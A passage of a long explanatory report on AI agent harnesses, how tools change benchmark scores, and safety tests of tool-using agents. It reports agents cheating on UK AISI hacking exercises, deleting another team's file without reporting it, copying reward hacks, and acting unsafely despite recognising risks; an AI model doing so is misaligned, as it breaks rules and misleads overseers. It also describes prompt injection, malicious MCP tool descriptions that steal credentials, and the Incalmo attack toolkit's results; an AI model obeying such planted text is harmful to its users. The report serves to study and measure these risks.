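The amount of material to review also grows. Treude and Baltes's 30 sessions produced about four proposals each, so a company running 100 sessions a day would have more than 400 proposals to read each day. Xu's 49-line harness grew to between 221 and 1,086 lines in five rounds. Even reading all the code may not be enough. The rule that broke the GAIA2 tasks came from an attempt to improve other work, and a reviewer would have had to rerun the affected tasks to find the damage.

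Xu recommends reviewing such code before use and keeping safeguards outside the part that the agent can edit. In the experiment, a fixed outer program sent requests to the model, ran its commands and recorded everything. It accepted changes only to the harness, and the model had very limited internet access while editing. These measures limit what a bad tool can reach, but they don't show that the tool works. Xu's program accepted any new version of the harness that ran, including Luna's faulty one.

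A company can avoid most of this by letting agents write programs that call only approved tools. In Mak and colleagues' tests, agents with this restriction scored 21.2 points lower than agents with a shell on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points lower on APEX-Agents. The company could also let the agent propose new tools and have a person add them to the approved list between tasks. This would recover some of the loss only if the person has time to review the proposals.

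## Experiments that change the tools and keep the model

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, as GPT-4.1's two very different results on ETOM showed. To separate their effects, a researcher can run one model on the same tasks with different tools and compare the scores. If the score rises from 40% to 65%, the model's knowledge can't explain the rise, because that knowledge was the same in both runs.

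When the model changes along with the tools, their effects are hard to separate. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people attempting hacking challenges gained no statistically significant advantage from AI assistance. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, later solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. By then the model, the harness and the person's role had all changed, so these results don't show how much the tools contributed.

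*MedicalHarness* (2026) lists what to hold fixed when swapping harnesses: the tasks, the exact version of the model, the software that serves it, the amount of text it can take in, the time limit and the random seeds. For a model m and two harnesses h₀ and h₁, the effect of the swap is then

effect = average score(m, h₁) − average score(m, h₀)

Two identical runs can give different scores, so *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reruns each model with nothing changed to see whether scores differ more between two harnesses than between two runs of the same harness.

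### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation spent on training to raise performance as much as the tool does. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the tool, and a model without the tool needs computation C′ to reach the same score, then

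compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a search tool raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and a model without search would need five times the training computation to reach 60%. The gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated it for tools and for other additions made after training:

| Addition | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
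|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT | Question answering | Over 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| LATS, an agent harness | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues say "over" because they ran no experiments of their own and were limited to published results. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain had to be more than 20. On a different set of questions, Toolformer beat only a model with about seven times its training computation. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also doesn't make the model as useful in general as one trained with 20 times the computation, since a calculator helps only with calculation. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the whole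 set was informative about the typical size of the benefit.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues returned to the question with newer data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models. They compared a general harness with harnesses that were mostly specific to one benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised harness cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so they equate the largest savings with roughly two years of progress. These savings are in the cost of running a model, not training one, so they can't directly replace Davidson and colleagues' figures. The specialised harnesses may also work well only on the benchmarks they were made for. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the switch helped some models and harmed others.

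### Incalmo: a toolkit in place of skill

Researchers at Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found a much larger effect in computer security. They built Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's high-level instructions into exact commands, and tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Anthropic reports that models with the toolkit fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 extracted any data, a single file.

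A later version of the research paper, by Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), *Incalmo*, expanded the test to 40 networks. Claude Sonnet 4 had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network with Incalmo, and five more with a plain shell and a prompt written with an expert's help:

| Result | Shell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Captured at least one critical asset in at least one attempt | 3 networks | 37 networks |
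| Did so in all five attempts | 0 networks | 28 networks |
| Captured every critical asset over the five attempts | 0 networks | 9 networks |

An attack counted among the 37 successes if it captured at least one important file or computer, even if it missed others. Each successful attack cost no more than $15 in model use.

The shell already gave the model the wider action space, but the model lacked the skill to use it well. In a sample of the networks, between 47% and 90% of the shell agents' commands had nothing to do with the goal, depending on the model and the network. Incalmo instead offered five broad tasks, which ordinary software written by experts carried out. Singer and colleagues then replaced the five tasks with 19 narrower actions, similar to those the toolkit used internally. None of the ten models they tried could combine these actions well enough to succeed on any of ten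 networks.

With the full toolkit, smaller models succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with a shell succeeded on two. Singer and colleagues also replaced the expert software with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in a trial on three networks. The model failed on all three when it carried out all five tasks itself. When it took over just one task, it could succeed on all three, depending on the task. The toolkit supplied skill that the model lacked, so Incalmo's scores partly measure its designers' skill.

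They designed it under favourable conditions, since the simulated networks had no defenders and their weaknesses were already publicly known. Anthropic adds that some of the tools were built for these scenarios and that real networks would require new ones.

In Bechard and colleagues' office tests, by contrast, a terminal beat specialised tools. Those tools had gaps, while Incalmo's covered every stage of the job.

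### The same networks without the toolkit

Anthropic later tested newer models on these networks without Incalmo, giving them only a shell on a computer with standard security software, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as earlier models on almost every measure, and succeeded on a type of network where they had all failed. On five other networks, no model captured anything.

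A follow-up from Anthropic compares three combinations of model and tools on a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Sonnet 3.5 with a shell stopped early. Sonnet 3.5 with the Incalmo toolkit took data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 with standard tools succeeded in two of five attempts, and the published account of one run mentions data from at least two databases. The newer model sometimes succeeded without the toolkit, but less reliably, and it made no meaningful progress without it on five of the nine networks tested.

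The comparison leaves out Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so we can't tell whether the toolkit's benefit shrank or whether the toolkit would have raised the newer model's score just as much. The experiment does show that a toolkit can stop being necessary for a given task, but not that it stops being useful.

These results were out of date within months. In April 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an entire simulated attack on a corporate network by itself, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network was small and weakly defended, and again had no active defenders. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.6 found serious software flaws "without task-specific tooling, custom scaffolding, or specialized prompting". This is a developer's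 description of its own early tests, but it supports the same conclusion.

### What a better model can and can't replace

The benefit of tools can also shrink while a model is training. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions about images using visual tools. The benefit, measured as accuracy with the tools minus accuracy without them, peaked at 6.4 percentage points early in training and then fell to 3.6, although the model's overall score was still rising. The model was probably learning to do for itself part of what the tools had done.

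Other questions needed details that the model loses when it converts an image into its internal form. A tool that goes back to the original image can recover those details, but extra skill alone can't. Similarly, even an expert model can't list Ana's failed payments without access to the database.

A harness can also supply computation that the model alone doesn't perform. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which "student" models learned to work without a harness from a "teacher" model inside one. Students of the same size as the teacher performed worse than it did. Larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The paper explains this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A harness that runs a search procedure can take many steps in sequence,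 such as following paths through a maze, while a model that answers after only a little written reasoning takes far fewer. Under the standard assumption that the problem class TC⁰ doesn't contain all of the class NL, such a model can't perform some searches however well it is trained. Letting the model write more before answering can remove this limit, but it uses more tokens.

### One call at a time, or a whole program

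Sending Ana's 61 emails one call at a time takes 61 rounds, and the harness sends the model the whole conversation again in each. Suppose the instructions and tool definitions take 2,000 tokens and each call with its result adds 300. The model then reads

61 × 2,000 + 300 × (0 + 1 + … + 60) = 671,000 tokens

If the model writes a program that loops over the customers, it reads the 2,000 tokens once and then reads a short summary of what happened. A model that puts many independent calls into one reply also avoids most of the repetition, but not every harness allows this. In the tests reported in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), every MCP call waited for the previous one, even when the two were independent. Failed calls could also make the prompts grow out of control.

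A 2024 study of a system called CodeAct compared programs with structured calls. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, cite its main result, that programs raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20% and took 30% fewer rounds. They repeated the comparison with 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Eleven models did at least as well with programs. Of those eleven, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 73.5% to 84.1%, and the differences for the other nine were within the margins of error.

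Three models did far worse with programs. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1% and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. They wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed a line break, so any script longer than one line crashed. A specific fault in some models fits the data better than Patel and colleagues' conclusion that success with programs depends on a model's generation. GPT-5.4-mini had the problem even though it came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which did not.

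Patel and colleagues also tested chains of two to 20 calls, in which each call needs the result of the one before. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 80.8% to 96.2% with programs, and the average advantage of programs was largest in the longest chains. But seven of the 14 models did worse with programs, and only six did better. The test was also artificial, because its tools recorded calls without returning real results, so a model writing a program had to work out every intermediate value itself. In normal use, the program would pass the first tool's result to the second.

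Programs had a clearer advantage when a task required many independent calls at once. With structured calls, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making the calls altogether once a task needed more than about 70, but with programs it still listed every call when a task needed 100.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compared the two methods on MCP servers. Programs used fewer tokens, fewer rounds and less time with every model and server tested, and task quality was about the same in most configurations. Programs were weak at handling conditions that the model had left out. If Ana's program has no instruction for a customer without an email address, it may crash or skip the customer, whereas an agent working one call at a time can see the problem and respond.

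### A notation the models had never seen

Deja (2026), in *tok*, tested how much help a model needs with something it couldn't have learned in training. Tok is a new text notation for diagrams of business processes. A diagram of Ana's chore would have boxes for finding the failed payments and sending the emails, joined by arrows. Four models turned written descriptions of processes into tok under three conditions:

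- *Reference page*: the model received one page of instructions. The harness checked each answer and returned any error messages, for up to four attempts.
- *Short instructions and a checker*: the model received the same page and a five-step procedure, and could call the checker as a tool.
- *Long instructions and several tools*: the model had to call a tool to read the reference page, and had other tools as well.

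The table gives the share of valid diagrams and the average tokens per run for the first 42 descriptions:

| Model | Reference page | Short instructions and a checker | Long instructions and several tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.8%; 7,700 | 100%; 17,400 | 100%; 39,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.6%; 13,600 | 100%; 28,300 | 97.6%; 72,900 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 85.7%; 11,700 | 97.6%; 35,700 | 88.1%; 76,100 |
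| Beam | 96.4%; 13,500 | 100%; 35,900 | 100%; 59,400 |

Letting the model call the checker itself took roughly two to three times as many tokens as the reference page. After Deja corrected for the number of comparisons, the increases in tokens were statistically significant, but none of the differences in validity in this table were. The long instructions used the most tokens because the reference page, once fetched, stayed in the conversation and was sent to the model again in every later round.

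All three conditions included feedback from the checker, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the feedback itself. A valid diagram can also describe the wrong process. Deja compared the order of activities with a reference answer, and even Sonnet 5.5 scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on these descriptions. That score barely changed when the tools changed.

A parameter's name had one of the largest effects. Deja had the models write the same diagrams in an established XML format, which they knew from training. Beam produced a valid diagram every time with the reference page, but only 23.8% of the time with the short instructions and a checker. The checker's parameter was called `xml`, and it arrived empty in nearly all of Beam's calls. When Deja renamed it `text`, the document arrived in all three trials. A tester who saw only the 23.8% would have concluded that Beam couldn't write the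 format.

### How much the harness moves a score

Many comparisons find that the harness has a large effect on scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of five models on GAIA in which switching among three harnesses changed one model's score by up to 28 points. More features don't guarantee a better score. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's reported scores on software repair range from 23.2% with SWE-agent to 38.8% with Agentless, which follows a deliberately narrow procedure.

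Some of these gaps come from differences in how the harnesses were installed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

In other experiments, changing the harness had almost no effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models on 642 programming tasks with three harnesses, one of which offered only a shell. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested AI research tasks, three models kept the same ranking under three harness settings, and each model's best result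 out of three changed by at most 0.035 on the benchmark's scale. Average results changed a little more, so the harness mainly affected consistency.

Gundlach and colleagues found that harnesses explained more of the variation in their data than models did, the opposite of what *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found. The results probably differ because the two groups compared different kinds of harness. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised harnesses with a general one, while all three harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suited programming and could run commands. A harness makes a large difference when it supplies something the task needs and the others lack.

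Stronger models may also depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on images and other media and found that the higher a model's average score, the less its score tended to vary between harnesses (a correlation of −0.57). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

### What a tester should assume

A test with poor tools can make a model look safer than it is. A tester who gave Sonnet 4 only a shell would have seen it succeed on 3 of 40 networks, while a user who gave it Incalmo could have seen it succeed on 37. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code, so the user wouldn't have needed the skill to build it.

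If S(m, h) is the true success rate of model m with harness h, a user who can choose freely among harnesses can reach

max over h of S(m, h)

Testing a model with only one harness gives a lower bound on what it can do. Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing the test to fit its purpose, using a product's own harness to predict how the product will perform, or trying several harnesses and taking the best result to find the most a model can do.

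Taking the best score can also overstate performance, because it favours lucky runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks with any of five harnesses. If a tester runs each harness once, the best of the five scores will be about 59% on average, although no harness is better than the others. The tester should rerun the winning harness before believing the higher figure.

More elaborate tools don't always raise the estimate of a model's ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical essay, argues that METR understates current ability because its harness is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with Opus 4.5 and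 GPT-5, and found that neither product outperformed METR's default harnesses, one of which is a very simple loop. The result covers two models on one set of tasks, but it shows that a simple harness doesn't necessarily perform poorly.

Performance also depends on how much computation a model can use per attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Performance kept rising with more computation per attempt throughout the range tested. A test that stops early can therefore miss abilities even when the model has the right tools. The harness can also affect how often a model refuses requests. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some models refused harmful requests much less often in one harness than in another.

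Testers can't try tools that don't exist yet, so Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer: a developer should put protective measures in place before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. They point out that adding tools usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can improve a model this way than could train one. The right size for the buffer is hard to determine. Incalmo raised the success rate on its test networks from 7.5% to 92.5%, but its designers knew what kind of networks it would face, and most tools in the other experiments made a much smaller difference.

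## Experiments on how safely models use tools

Better tools help a model finish more tasks, but they also let a careless step do more damage. If a user asks in a chat whether to add `-delete` to a command they haven't checked, almost any model will warn them. An agent with a shell can write and run the same command midway through a long task, when nobody has asked it about risks.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

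Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested whether the warning carries over into action. They used ToolEmu, a collection of 144 test cases with 311 tools, in which a language model plays the part of the tools. If the agent calls a tool that deletes a file, the model writes a plausible reply and no file disappears. Tang and colleagues ran several agents on these cases and collected 934 *trajectories*, records of each agent's actions and the results it received. A judge model picked out 524 that contained a risky action. After removing near-duplicates and filtering the rest by hand, they kept 328 and turned each into three tests:

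- *Knowledge*: the model reads a short, general description, for example of an agent that deletes files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they matter. It passes if it answers yes when asked whether this is risky.
- *Identification*: the model reads the trajectory itself, with the user's request, the tool calls and the results. Again it passes if it answers yes.
- *Execution*: the model receives the trajectory up to the point before the risky action and carries on with the task. A judge model scores the safety of its next actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

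| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |

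On average the models recognised 78.2% of the risks in the trajectories but acted safely in only 13.3% of the same situations. More capable models did no better at turning recognition into safe action, as the correlation between general ability and the size of this second gap was close to zero (−0.06). DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason step by step, recognised as many risks as any other model and still failed more than 80% of the execution tests. Tang and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect that developers do most of their safety training in conversations and that it carries over poorly to tool use.

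The design probably exaggerates the gap. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that answered yes to everything would have scored 100% on the first two tests. Including harmless cases would have shown how well the models tell the two apart. The cases also came from situations in which some agent had already gone wrong, so 13.3% is not the rate of safe behaviour on ordinary tasks. The judge found no risky action in 44% of the original 934 trajectories. The strict pass mark matters less, because Tang and colleagues report average safety scores between 0.79 and 1.43 out of 3 for eight models.

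### A review before each action

If a model recognises risks better than it avoids them, a second call to the same model can check what the first one proposes. Tang and colleagues built such a *verifier*, which checks each proposed action before it runs. If it finds a risky call that the user hasn't confirmed, it writes a criticism, and the agent tries again. Before the verifier's check, an *abstractor* rewrites the trajectory as a general description, because the models had done best on those. In one case about sharing financial data, the verifier flagged the range of dates when used without the abstractor, but with it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

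They compared this system with agents that received no safety advice and with agents whose prompts contained detailed safety guidelines:

| Model | No safety advice | Safety guidelines | Verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Average of eight models | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

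The average pass rate rose by 55.3 percentage points. The paper calls this a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but failures fell from 86% of tests to 31%, a reduction of nearly two thirds. More than half of the improvement came from the guidelines, which took almost no effort to add.

A verifier that objected to everything would prevent risky actions but make the agent useless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score instead rose, from 0.99 out of 3 without safety advice to 1.52 with the guidelines and 1.45 with the verifier. This rise is indirect evidence that the models can tell risky actions from harmless ones, which the first two tests could not establish. One round of criticism produced most of the benefit, so the extra computation was modest. However, the verifier and the agent are the same model, so both can miss the same risk. Even the best result in the table leaves one case in five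 unsafe, which is far too many if the agent can issue refunds.

### The gap in newer models

All nine models are several generations old. The closest check on newer ones is from UK AISI, which looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability in 2026. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of an exercise or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. None of the prompts told the models to cheat. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

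All five models AISI tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed concern about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable.

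In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the model showed its knowledge in a separate conversation, so it might have failed to apply that knowledge while working. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the objection during the same run, so reminding it in the prompt would have added no new information. Mythos Preview's behaviour looks more like a disagreement about whether the rule applied. When AISI asked the models afterwards about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time, compared with 98% or more in the knowledge test. But breaking the rules of an exercise differs from harming a user, and hacking exercises reward people for finding ways around obstacles. AISI's results therefore don't provide a current figure to replace the 13.3%, but they do show that newer models can still identify a prohibited action and take it anyway.

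### Prompt injection

In these tests the agent causes harm while working for its user, but an attacker can also try to take control of it with a prompt injection. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that attackers plant instructions in data that a system is likely to retrieve. For example, one of Ana's customers could attach a note to a payment and word it like an instruction from the company to issue a refund. The payment tool returns the note, the harness adds it to the conversation, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as Ana's request. The harness can label the note as data, but the model has to learn in training to respect the label.

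The damage an agent can do depends on its tools. An agent that can only list payments might give Ana a false summary, while one with a refund tool might send the money. Ana may not find out in either case, because she usually reads only the agent's final message.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of concealment in a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition, and British and US government institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped to design it. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model, according to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Many people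 competing for a prize will find rare weaknesses, so this result is better evidence that an attack can work than of how often one does.

The success rate also depends on how many times an attacker can try. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

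1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts is much lower, so some attacks probably failed nearly every time while others succeeded easily. A company that quotes only the 4.7% gives its customers a poor idea of how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

Gray Swan's results from December 2026 vary widely among current models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds: 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, slightly more for the Claude models, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The lowest rates are far below Opus 4.5's, but the difference may partly reflect a change in the attacks. Zico Kolter, a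 co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that attackers once only had to order a model to disregard earlier instructions, but now write long passages that gradually come to look like ordinary context.

### Misleading tool descriptions

In MCP, the attacker may also be a tool's provider, because the model chooses tools by descriptions that their providers write. Even the authorization rules of July 2026 include no check of these descriptions. A dishonest description can exaggerate what the tool does, disparage a competing tool or contain instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose.

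Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, sorted 31 kinds of attack on MCP systems into four groups and built a toolkit for testing most of them. In one experiment they added a malicious tool alongside harmless existing ones and ran each combination ten times. An attack counted as successful if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result that its author intended:

| What the description does | Weather tool | Fetch tool | Server search | Tool runner |
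|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the existing tool is out of date | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Presents its own tool as the best choice | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Changes how the agent uses another tool | 80% | 70% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first kind worked in 35 of 40 runs and the second in 29 of 40. Ten runs per cell are too few to compare cells, since 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 94%. But the agents followed the false descriptions in at least half of the runs in every cell, so the general result doesn't depend on any one cell. The third kind doesn't require the agent to call the malicious tool, because that tool's description is already in the prompt when the agent uses the legitimate one.

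In Guo and colleagues' experiments, agents asked the user before deleting a file or running code, but not before reading, copying or creating a file. The description of a fake stock-price tool included an instruction to copy a settings file before looking up the price, and the agent did so without asking. Settings files often hold credentials for other services, so a harness that asks for approval only before obviously dangerous operations can miss the theft of those credentials.

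Two other attacks affect agents that keep tools for a long time. In one, the provider offers an honest tool and changes its description after users have come to trust it. This worked in eight of ten runs. The remedy is for the harness to tie approval to one exact version, as with self-built tools that change after approval. In the other attack, an agent writes a new tool and copies a fault from one it already has. Guo and colleagues gave an agent an addition tool that secretly collected private data, then asked for a similar tool for subtraction. The agent reproduced the leak unprompted. Attacks of this kind worked in seven of ten runs. Removing the original malicious server would leave the copy in place.

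These rates date from 2025, and later training may have made models more suspicious of tool descriptions. Gray Swan's newer measurements cover prompt injection in general, so they don't show how much the rates for misleading descriptions have changed.

### The same tools with different models

Two models with the same tools can behave very differently, even without an attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

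Gray Swan runs the scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the software that scores it, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of files for building software. One agent freed up space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The measure therefore includes damage to other people's work as well as attempts to fool a test.

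| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If Ana's company gave each model 1,000 tasks like these, with the same tools and permissions, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about eight and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 628. A list of an agent's tools shows what it could damage, but the probability of damage depends heavily on the model. The risk is the possible damage multiplied by that probability. The Decoder reports that AISI warns the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, because a more capable model can do more harm and hide it better.

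Small differences in the table mean little. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so Gray Swan's data can't establish that it cheats less than a model that scores 8.0%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking changes with the kind of risk. Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best but cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails might reasonably choose a different model than a company whose agent works only on trusted files.

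How often a model cheats can also change with what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid told the agents that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The effect also carried over to new problems with no earlier work to look at, where 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate among agents tested separately may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents cheat in a team that shares its files and tools.

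### How far the tests apply to real use

Simulated tools can change the behaviour that a tester wants to measure. In ToolEmu, a model invents the results of every call, and an inconsistent result might make the agent realise that the tools aren't real. The agent could then become more careful, because it suspects a safety test, or less careful, because it can't damage any real files. A tester who sees only the simulation can't tell whether it makes the agent look safer or less safe than it is. Running the same tasks on disposable copies of real software would remove some of the clues, but an agent might still notice fictional data, such as made-up customers.

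A success rate for attacks also differs from a rate of harm. To estimate the harm to Ana's company, one would need to know how many customers try to manipulate the agent, what its tools let them do and whether anyone can undo the damage. MCPXKIT shows how hard it is to put severity into a number. Guo and colleagues combined success, danger, persistence and difficulty into a score out of 10. Attacks that added content to files scored 8.38, and attacks that read secrets from files scored 3.85. Both worked in ten runs out of ten. The scores differ only because reading leaves no lasting change on the computer, even though a thief who has read a key can use it until someone replaces it.

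Published tests also influence the models that developers build next. A developer who trains a model against known attacks may lower its score without making it safer against new ones. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because real attackers adapt. Gray Swan reduces both problems by keeping its test items private and using attacks from its public competitions. It pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so its independence depends partly on how well it separates the two. Developers couldn't have adjusted their models to the tracker's published results before its first edition, but they can before later ones.

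Controlled tests are the only safe way to learn how often an agent takes an action that nobody can undo. Ana's company can't give an agent its only copy of the payments database and wait to see whether it deletes the data. In a simulation, a tester can restore the database and run the same task again, with another model or with a verifier. The tester also knows how many runs ended well, which a report of a single accident can't show. These are good reasons to test before deployment, but the simulated rate may not match the real one, and the test has to stay contained. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a UK safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online. A tester who gives an agent internet access has to restrict its accounts and connections as carefully as a company would in live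 use.

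## What records of published tools show

Simulations can show how often an agent would misuse a refund tool, but they can't show how many agents have such a tool. Public records provide some of this information, because developers publish MCP servers on code-sharing sites and software registries count downloads. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of UK AISI and the University of Oxford, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein also found download figures for 3,854 of the servers, which offer 42,498 of the tools.

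### How Stein sorted the tools

Stein started with 73,338 possible servers, mostly from GitHub and from Smithery, an MCP directory. Removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred and pages that weren't really servers left 19,388. The tools come from each server's documentation, so the catalogue includes a tool whether or not it works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled them in three ways:

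- *Direct impact*: each tool serves perception, reasoning or action, the three purposes in NIST's table of functions. Only action tools change anything outside the model.
- *Generality*: a narrow tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's payment service. A general tool gives access to an open one, such as the web or a whole computer. The model labelled each server, and all the server's tools received the same label.
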